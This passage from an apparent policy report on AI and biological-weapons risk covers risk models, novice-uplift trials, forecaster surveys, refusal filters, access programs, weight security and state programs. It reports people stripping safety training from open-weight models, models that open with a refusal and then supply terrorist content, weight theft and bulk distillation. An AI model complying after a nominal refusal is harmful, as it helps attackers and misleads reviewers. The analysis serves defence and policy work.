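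None of the six attributes in Zhang's scheme concerns motive, and because the scheme describes adversaries, it does not cover accidents. It would still be most useful to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards if it has misjudged the attacker, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Yet major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind.

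## Tests of whether AI helps novices

Companies can measure whether a chatbot helps novices, but a test score alone does not show how many people might die. Luca Righetti tried to connect the two in a 2025 report for GovAI, which is also the most careful case for concentrating on lone actors. He chose them because they are among the least likely to succeed now, so AI has more room to improve their chances, and because a contagious virus could kill far more people than most other weapons.

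### From a test score to expected deaths

Righetti defines a lone actor as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. This includes Bruce Ivins but excludes Aum Shinrikyo. He defines an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He thinks a very large anthrax attack could kill as many people as a pandemic, but he leaves anthrax out because such an attack would probably take a better-resourced group. He also says misuse by states needs separate analysis and suggests reading his total as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

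He describes three barriers that a lone attacker faces: knowing which virus would spread, having the laboratory skill to make it, and carrying out the plan without getting stuck or caught. Many of the specialists he interviewed doubted that any single barrier would stop every such attacker.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, R = N × a × s × h, Righetti in effect splits s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, into three parts:

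R = N × a × (L × O × E) × h

L is the chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory, O is the chance of also managing the practical side, and E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. He sets E at about 20 percent and h, the toll of an epidemic, at about 2.5 million deaths. The other values differ by education. The table gives his central estimates for today and for a scenario in which AI is good at coaching laboratory work and at planning. The last row is the product of the others.

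| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (N) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Practical success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year (a) | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
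| Share of the lone-actor risk | 74%, falling to 21% | 19%, rising to 60% | 6%, rising to 18% |

Righetti ties the scenario to observable results. In a randomized trial, AI would have to let 10 more of every 100 people with a bachelor's degree make a known virus within three months. In a second test, it would have to help such people write attack plans that expert judges rate 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams of three with only the internet scored 3.5.

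Righetti's simulations give a 0.15 percent chance a year that a lone actor causes an epidemic today (90 percent interval 0.02 to 1.4 percent). In the scenario, the chance rises to about 1 percent (interval 0.15 to almost 13 percent), and the median estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He recommends targeted safeguards and warns against overreaction, since natural pandemics and other health problems also need funding.

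The shares in the last row matter most for the choice of actor. By Righetti's figures, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of today's risk from lone actors, although people with bachelor's degrees outnumber them by more than 100 to one. Novices become the larger source only after AI has helped them a great deal. Righetti's scenario assumes that AI raises the success rate of people with bachelor's degrees by 10 percentage points and doubles the rate for people with doctorates. Because he chose both numbers, the calculation can't show that novices gain more than experts.

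Motive accounts for much of the rest. Righetti assumes that if success became easier, twice as many people without doctorates would try. If their willingness stayed the same, the annual chance of an epidemic in the scenario would be about 0.7 percent by the table's arithmetic, instead of 1.1. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from the assumed change in willingness, which no test of a model can measure. A main basis for his estimate of the present rate was a judgment that about two people with doctorates in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. Like Hersman and Nelson, he thinks governments may hold better information on this.

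Eleven reviewers put their own numbers into the model. Five were superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. The other six were specialists, including Casagrande and Kathleen Vogel, a longstanding critic of purely technical assessments of the threat. The median reviewer thought the scenario would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and the expected number of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his draft estimates first, which may have pulled their answers toward his. They also disagreed so much that some of their ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

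### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Righetti was also a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the best available test of whether chatbots give novices this kind of help. The nonprofit Active Site ran the experiment in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

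The organizers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They received goals and safety training but no scientific instructions. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

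Four people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to conclude that the chatbots were useless or harmful. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

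Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group would succeed. Success was much rarer than that, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Other results favored the chatbots. Of the people who had them, 69 percent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the chatbot group reached the step in 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with chatbots were 1.42 times as successful on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest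 benefit, but no benefit is still plausible. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison the researchers had registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough 95 percent interval from the counts runs from 10 percentage points lower with chatbots to 7 points higher. Righetti's scenario needs a gain of 10 points, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of it, at least for these people and tasks. The comparison is inexact because his scenario covers a complete procedure over three months, while the trial divided the work into separate tasks over eight weeks.

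The pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole, with an upper limit of 2.35. If AI multiplied the laboratory success of everyone without a doctorate by 1.32 and changed nothing else in Righetti's table, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.16 to 0.18 percent. People with doctorates would still account for about two-thirds of that chance. At the upper limit, the chance would be 0.22 percent, and people with doctorates would still account for more than half of it. On these numbers, the case for putting novices first depends on what later models can do.

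The participants' behavior helps explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. The chatbots often gave wrong answers when participants asked which materials to use for assembling DNA, and novices had little basis for spotting the errors. People who used the chatbots more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

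The trial also produced results that those who emphasize tacit knowledge need to explain. Hong and colleagues had expected growing human cells to be hard for the same reason that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it without a mentor, and five people completed the whole sequence that way. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, though, so these successes do not show that a novice could set up a laboratory and finish a real project.

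Newer models might produce a different result. GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have approached perfect scores on most public biology tests and outscored human experts. But such scores are a poor guide to laboratory work, since the trial's organizers chose their models partly for high scores on these tests and the novices who used them still mostly failed. A repeat could find the same gap between test scores and laboratory results, or find that better image recognition and fewer mistakes had closed it. People are also becoming more practiced at using chatbots, which could raise the benefit even if the models stayed the same.

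### Written plans and answers on a screen

Chatbots look much more useful in tests with written tasks. Anthropic has run several controlled trials of how well people can plan to obtain a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the one behind the Claude Opus 4 decision. Contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte, where Casagrande is a managing director, graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

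The plans that people wrote with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. That doesn't mean they were 2.53 times as likely to work, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. The trial also had so few participants that a handful of unusually good or bad writers could have changed the result substantially. Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out dangerous help to novices, and the trial was reasonable evidence for that. The laboratory trial doesn't show that the company was wrong to add safeguards, because the interval around its result was too wide to rule out useful help either.

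Earlier planning studies had found less evidence that models help. *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, a question on a prediction market, quotes the results of two from early 2024. RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans that people wrote with and without a model, and the OpenAI study whose data Walsh used had no significant result either. Models improved a great deal between those studies and Anthropic's, which may explain the different results, but the tasks and grading also changed.

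*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the study, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had the internet but no chatbot.

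This result fits with the laboratory trial better than it first appears to. The models could answer many of the questions on their own, and often outscored the novices who were using them, so a novice could do well by passing on the chatbot's answer. In laboratory work, somebody still has to carry out the advice. The comparison with experts also favored the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

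Anthropic ran two further trials with human participants for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it assessed in April 2026. In one, people wrote virology protocols, and graders counted the critical failures. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the results, gives an average of 4.3 failures with the new model and 6.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an entry in an unofficial wiki, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet. If these numbers are right, people using the new model had well over half fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, according to *Section 2*, and one critical failure may be enough to stop the work. The chance of success could therefore stay near zero as failures steadily decrease, then rise quickly as the last few disappear.

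| Trial | Who took part | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2024 | Small teams | Internet only | Viability of written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Internet only | Quality of written answers | No significant difference |
| Future of Life Institute on Anthropic's trial, 2025 | Contractors, in groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | Score of a written plan | 2.53 times |
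| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet only | Completion of laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| *Section 2* on Anthropic's trial, 2026 | People writing virology protocols | Earlier model | Critical failures in the protocol | 4.3 against 6.6 |

Only one of these six trials measured laboratory success, and its main result did not show that chatbots helped. Planning still matters, because an attacker who cannot plan will not get as far as the laboratory. But in Righetti's formula a better plan mainly raises O, and he keeps O unchanged in his scenario. He assumes that graduates who master the laboratory work with AI's help would be less able on average than the few who manage it today, and that AI's help with planning would roughly make up for this.

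### How forecasters changed their minds

Because there is no record of such attacks, several researchers have asked people to estimate the risk directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 specialists and 22 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put it at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

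This fivefold rise resembles Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates are not independent, because he used the survey's answers to help set several of his own values. The forecasts also don't divide the risk among lone actors, groups and governments, so a specialist who mainly feared a state program could have given the same 1.5 percent as one who mainly feared novices.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence. The superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8 and 16 percent. The 17 virologists overestimated the beginners most, with forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. This is surprising because they knew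 the work best, but they may have forgotten how long it took them to learn. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the real result, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The question covered accidents as well as deliberate attacks. This small change is reasonable if the forecasters were thinking mainly about later models or about dangers unrelated to novices.

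The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial. If 25 percent of novices with chatbots succeeded, compared with 5 percent without, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in skill would roughly double the risk, probably because an attacker needs more than skill and much of the risk comes from other sources. The forecasters did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the chatbot group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models improve on written tests, so repeating the trial would be more useful than another survey.

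### Whether trained people gain more

Trained people might gain more from AI than novices because they can tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why their novices gained so little while other researchers have reported AI systems speeding up the work of trained scientists. But comparing separate studies provides only weak evidence, because the tasks and the measures of success differ as well as the people.

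The trial can't settle whether prior experience of biology changes how much chatbots help. The researchers found no clear sign that it did when participants were growing cells, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so they were comparing people who knew almost nothing with people who knew a little more.

OpenAI's study, which included both biology experts and students, is the closest to a direct comparison. It found no significant results, but *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* quotes the company's view that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This hints that experts benefit more, though the model was old and the test was written. Critics of the focus on novices could have used this evidence, because it suggests that the usual participants may not be the people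 who benefit most.

Part of the disagreement over whether AI helps novices or experts more is about how to measure the gain. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates by 20 percentage points and that of people with bachelor's degrees by only 10. But the rate doubles for people with doctorates and rises elevenfold for people with bachelor's degrees, who also account for most of the added risk because there are so many of them. The same table can therefore make either novices or experts look like the main beneficiaries, depending on whether someone reports only ratios or only percentage points.

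A test that is too easy can also fail to show how much AI helps an expert. A technician who already succeeds with 98 slides in 100 can improve by at most two, however good the AI is. To measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, researchers have to set a task she usually fails, or measure how long she takes, as the exercise with Mythos 5.2 tried to do.

Companies now need better evidence of this kind for their decisions. Anthropic's strongest models have already reached its first biological threshold, so the open question at each release is whether the model has reached the second, which concerns skilled teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to develop new ones with independent groups. If it does, the best evidence on experts could soon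 matter more to company decisions than the evidence on novices.

Hardly any tests cover organized groups or states. RAND tested small teams, and Anthropic has tested experts for two days at a time, but no published trial follows an experienced team through months of laboratory work with and without AI. Righetti's argument about numbers and the ease of recruiting novices are reasons to test them, but no measurement shows that they gain more from AI than other actors do.

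Active Site's method could fill much of this gap without involving weapons. Researchers could recruit people with doctorates, set them a harmless project outside their specialty, and give a randomly chosen half a chatbot. A second trial could do the same with teams of five and give them six months. The trials would show whether AI helps most when people have little skill or when they already have enough to use it, though neither would reproduce a secret government program.

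## How far refusals reach against states and insiders

Researchers usually switch off a model's safety filters to measure how much it could help an attacker, while the public gets the same model with the filters on. Refusal-based safeguards, the training and filters that make a hosted model decline dangerous requests, can therefore reduce the uplift that the trials measured. But they work only on people who have to use the company's servers and whom the company has not exempted. That includes many lone actors. A biologist with approved access is partly exempt, and a government may not need the company's servers at all.

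### Anthropic's measures and whom they cover

The main example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the measures and the attackers they are meant to stop.

Before release, developers use examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic already did this under its earlier, weaker standard. This behavior is part of the model itself, so the developer can't enforce it once somebody else has a copy.

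Filters are separate AI models that check the user's messages and the main model's answers, and block the exchange if it looks like work on a weapon. In 2025 they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at coaching through long, failure-prone work over many conversations, because the experts it consulted thought AI would contribute most there. It did not try to block every isolated fact. Righetti's scenario also assumes this kind of coaching, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts a chatbot can do well.

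Account monitoring happens after the model has answered. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, more powerful classifiers review conversations for misuse that the filters missed. They are too slow to stop an answer, but the company can use them to find where its filters failed, and it aims to fix serious weaknesses within days or weeks. Customer checks let the company relax some filters for organizations it has vetted.

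Another group of measures protects the model's weights, because a thief who copied them would have the model without the filters or the monitoring. An employee who wants access needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model took up 2,000 gigabytes and only 20 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed (both numbers are invented), a theft would take

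2,000 / 20 = 100 days

which gives the security staff time to notice it.

Anthropic has since made the filters broader and then more precise. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a filter flags a question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter might have flagged the early steps of that work.

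Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic planned to protect model weights from theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets at once. The standard explicitly excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated" insiders. "Sophisticated" here refers to access and covers any employee who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so even an ordinary engineer could be excluded.

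Anthropic left targeted state attacks out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make those attackers much more dangerous. That reason is now weaker, because in June 2026 the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, and in August it wrote that frontier models could accelerate state weapons programs. Anthropic (2026) had already given a different reason in February, when it rewrote its scaling policy and said that making models highly resistant to misuse by states would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company alone. This reason is more convincing but also more worrying, because it means the gap remains even though states might benefit from the models.

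| Measure | Lone actor | Organized group | Approved biologist | State program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Reduce help from hosted models | Reduce it, unless the group runs its own model | Relaxed for approved work | Matter little if the state has its own model |
| Account monitoring | Can notice requests an amateur has no ordinary reason to make | Can catch members who use hosted models | Harder, because dangerous and ordinary work look alike | Covers only hosted models |
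| Customer checks | Likely to fail them | Likely to fail them | Likely to pass them | Can keep out foreign institutes |
| Weight security, 2025 standard | In scope | In scope | In scope as an outsider | Only untargeted attacks in scope |

### Lone actors and organized groups

These measures work best against a lone novice, who has no institution to vouch for him, may be unable to run a large model himself, and would have trouble noticing bad advice from a weaker model. But one company's refusals protect the public less if another company's model answers the same question.

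*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), published in July by the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, compares 27 models using almost 2,500 single questions drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which a careless reviewer would count as a refusal. About a third of all answers gave more usable help than a web search easily would.

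Whether a model was open or closed did not determine its ranking. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. Only four of the 27 models were closed, however, so the comparison is weak. Two open-weight models whose safety training third parties had removed also ranked among the lowest, complying with 89 and 100 percent of requests. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse as reliably as most closed ones do, but it cannot prevent others from removing that training.

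The study is only indirect evidence about biology because it covered terrorism in general and its published summary gives no separate figure for biological weapons. It was also limited to English and to 26 of the 151 uses on the organization's list. It does support Hersman and Nelson's complaint about neglected weapons, since the models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

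An organized group has more options than a lone actor because it has money, time and members with different skills. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million on its biological program, and a group with that budget today could afford to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Groups also use models hosted by AI companies. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant organization, whose members had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. They were not working on biological weapons, so we can't infer from this case how well the biology filters hold. It does show that a ban in a company's terms of use did not stop an armed group from using its model. Each company also sees only its own accounts, so companies have a good reason to share information about suspicious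 users.

### Biologists with approved access

Filters that block virology requests also block them when they come from virologists. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", and both OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their safeguards for organizations they have vetted.

The checks in one such program are public. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organizations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialist model, requires a separate application. Applicants have to prove who they are, where they work and that they may apply on the organization's behalf. Their research has to fit the institution's mission, and they may use the access only for purposes OpenAI approves. To guard against insiders, the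 terms call for channels through which staff can report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for watching for insider threats. The organization has to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can cut off access at any time.

These conditions are sensible and go further than the background checks that Congress introduced after the anthrax letters, but they work mainly against impostors. Bruce Ivins would probably have qualified, because he had a verifiable identity, a post at an Army laboratory, and a research purpose that fitted the laboratory's mission. Regular attention from colleagues and supervisors would have been more likely to catch him, but OpenAI leaves that to the customer. It relies partly on the organization's own statement that these arrangements exist, so the protection is limited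 by the least careful institution it approves.

Monitoring could catch some of the rest, but it has to find very few people among many who ask similar questions. Imagine 100,000 approved scientists, of whom 10 intend harm, and a monitor that flags 90 percent of the harmful users and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 9 harmful users and about 1,000 innocent ones. The share of flagged scientists who intend harm would be

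9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percent

so investigators would have to clear about 110 people for each one they caught. An amateur is easier to pick out, because fewer people outside biology have a reason to discuss the same techniques.

Monitoring can still catch trained people. Anthropic noticed the working scientists in the cases it disclosed in September 2026, though those cases don't show how many others it missed. A record of who asked what may also deter an insider who hopes to escape suspicion, though not one who no longer cares about being caught. Investigators can use such records as evidence, as the FBI did when the laboratory's records of Ivins's working hours helped it build its case.

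*Made with Fable 5.1* describes Anthropic's newer, narrower Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, which lets biologists use Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, only a set of US organizations had access to the model, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. This restriction keeps foreign weapons institutes out but does not guard against an American insider, and each extension abroad will make affiliations harder to check.

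The new programs also give capable models to people who defend against biological weapons. In May, OpenAI began offering GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government partners (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that defenders should benefit most from advanced AI. That is reasonable, but giving defenders access also adds to the number of potential insiders, as the growth of biodefense did after 2001.

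### What a state can use instead

A government that wants AI for a weapons program has little reason to ask an American company for it, because it can train its own model, adapt a published one, or try to steal one.

Only some states could realistically train their own model. China has companies that build leading models and could presumably call on them. North Korea has no such companies, so open-weight models matter more to it. Those models have been catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, whereas Zhang cites an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year. If the lag in biology were the same, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 by about September 2025 on the newer estimate, or by May 2026 at the latest on the older one.

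The lag in biology may well be different, since such estimates measure general ability, but the direct evidence suggests that it is small. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to Zhang, and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. A later RAND evaluation found the capabilities of several open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led the work, adds that the safeguards in these models did little to hinder a capable user.

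She also cautions that getting information out of a model is one small step toward an attack, and that nobody knows how to test the whole path. The caution applies somewhat less to states than to anyone else. A state program already has the laboratories, materials and trained staff that a novice lacks, so advice may be closer to what it still needs. But the Soviet experience at Stepnogorsk suggests that even a well-equipped program can lack things that no document provides.

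Theft would give a state a better model than it could download. RAND researchers divide potential thieves into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable governments on their highest-priority operations. Zhang describes the second level as a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In a passage that Anthropic quotes, RAND says the security standard for defending against the top level is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can make theft slower and more expensive for a government, but it can't promise to prevent it.

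A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic describes this as an industrial business that uses thousands of fake accounts, and it strengthened its defenses against it in Fable 5.1. Its biology filters presumably help too, since a competitor can't train on answers the model never gives.

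### Which governments the United States accuses

The case for worrying about states depends partly on whether any of them has a biological weapons program now. In their 2026 threat assessment, as Anthropic summarizes it, US intelligence agencies concluded that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical programs, and that advances such as synthetic biology and genome editing could lead to new biological threats.

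The State Department has been more specific in its yearly reports on arms control. In the 2024 edition it concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It did not conclude this about Iran or China, the other two countries it discussed at length. It believed that Iran had not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes, and that China was engaged in work with possible military uses and had not shown that it had eliminated its earlier program. People who list the four countries together tend to obscure this difference.

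All four deny having such weapons. Russia has made counter-accusations, most prominently that the United States supported military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it took that complaint to the UN Security Council, where only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments regard the allegation as disinformation. The vote also illustrates how the BWC handles complaints, because any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation of itself.

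Outsiders can't fully judge the American accusations either, since the public reports give conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them. Intelligence agencies have been wrong in both directions. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, but after the invasion American inspectors found that it had abandoned the program years earlier. Western governments also underestimated the size of the Soviet program until scientists from it defected. The assessments justify planning for state programs, but they are weak evidence of how large the programs are or what AI would add to them.

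### Inspections, export controls and an AI verifier

Governments hold most of the tools that might work against states. The obvious gap is that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the ones that arrive.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. The plausible version is the kind of monitoring software that Kathleen Vogel has assessed, with countries' own declarations added to the records it searches.

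Such a system might help analysts decide where to look. Vogel's objection that software handles only what people have recorded is serious for secret programs. The base-rate problem with the approved biologists applies here too, since the world has thousands of legitimate laboratories and a handful of suspected weapons sites, and a vaccine plant shares much of its equipment with a weapons plant. Someone would therefore have to visit any site the software flagged, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Getting states to trust the analysis would also be harder than producing it, because neither Russia nor the United States would accept the verdict of a model the other had trained on its own intelligence. AI verification is worth developing as an aid to inspectors, but it can't replace them.

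The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among more than forty governments, already coordinates export licensing for dangerous organisms and for equipment that could help produce them. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are not members. Export controls are slow, and some goods get past them, but they affect laboratory work, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who favors them, thinks most programs get stuck.

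Controls on AI itself have been less successful. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it. The rule exempted open-weight models, because a license does little to control a file that anyone can download. The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which may slow the training of large general models but would do less to slow specialized biological ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model trained on good biological data can already do useful design work.

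### Whether partial protection is worth having

Critics can make a strong case that the companies' most visible safeguards work best on the people least able to build a weapon. They work less well on trained insiders, and a determined state can avoid them, while ordinary biologists face blocked questions and application forms.

The defense is that a measure can be worth having against one attacker without stopping all of them. Nobody removes the lock from a pharmacy because the pharmacist has a key. In the invented example used earlier to separate total risk from added risk, AI added 200 expected deaths a year through novices and 50 through states. Suppose that refusals prevented 80 percent of the first number and 10 percent of the second. They would save

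0.8 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 165

of the 250 added deaths, about two-thirds, even though they hardly touched the states. If AI instead added 300 deaths through states, the same safeguards would save 190 of 500, or 38 percent. They would still be worth having, but a company that pointed to them as its answer to biological risk would be leaving out most of the problem.

The 80 percent figure is also doubtful. It assumes that novices depend on hosted models, but with a four-month lag that is true only briefly. RAND's finding is somewhat reassuring, because it puts altered open-weight models within reach of "many capable actors" rather than everybody. It will be less reassuring if such models become easier to run.

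Defenders also argue that states face a threat of retaliation that a lone actor may not. This is a good reason to expect few state attacks but a poorer reason to expect few state programs, since the Soviet Union built its biological arsenal for decades while facing American nuclear weapons. Deterrence also depends on identifying the attacker, which took the FBI seven years in the anthrax case.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents Guerra's plan for four layers of defense: limits on dangerous information, controls on materials such as made-to-order DNA, early detection of misuse, and a response fast enough to contain an attack and identify the attacker. Guerra earlier built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for security risks. Refusals by AI models belong to the first layer. The last layer is most likely to influence a government, and no AI company can provide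 it alone.

Some of the cooperation that Hersman and Nelson asked for has begun. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. One of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If "anyone" includes states and insiders, the lab could run the trial that the companies haven't run, giving experienced teams months in a real laboratory with and without a model whose filters are off.

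## Laboratory accidents in AI biosecurity policy

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet industrial city of Sverdlovsk. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the secret Soviet weapons program, so the outbreak was both an accident and the result of state activity. Most AI policy treats biological harm as something people cause on purpose, and some critics think this gives accidents too little attention.

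### An accident inside a weapons program

A maintenance worker had removed an air filter from a vent at the plant, according to UTMB, a medical university in Texas. Nobody replaced it, so when production resumed the next morning, nothing stopped the spores from escaping. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Outsiders argued about the cause for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, doubted at first that there had been a leak, according to declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The intelligence came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson later investigated with his own team. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip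 running south from the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

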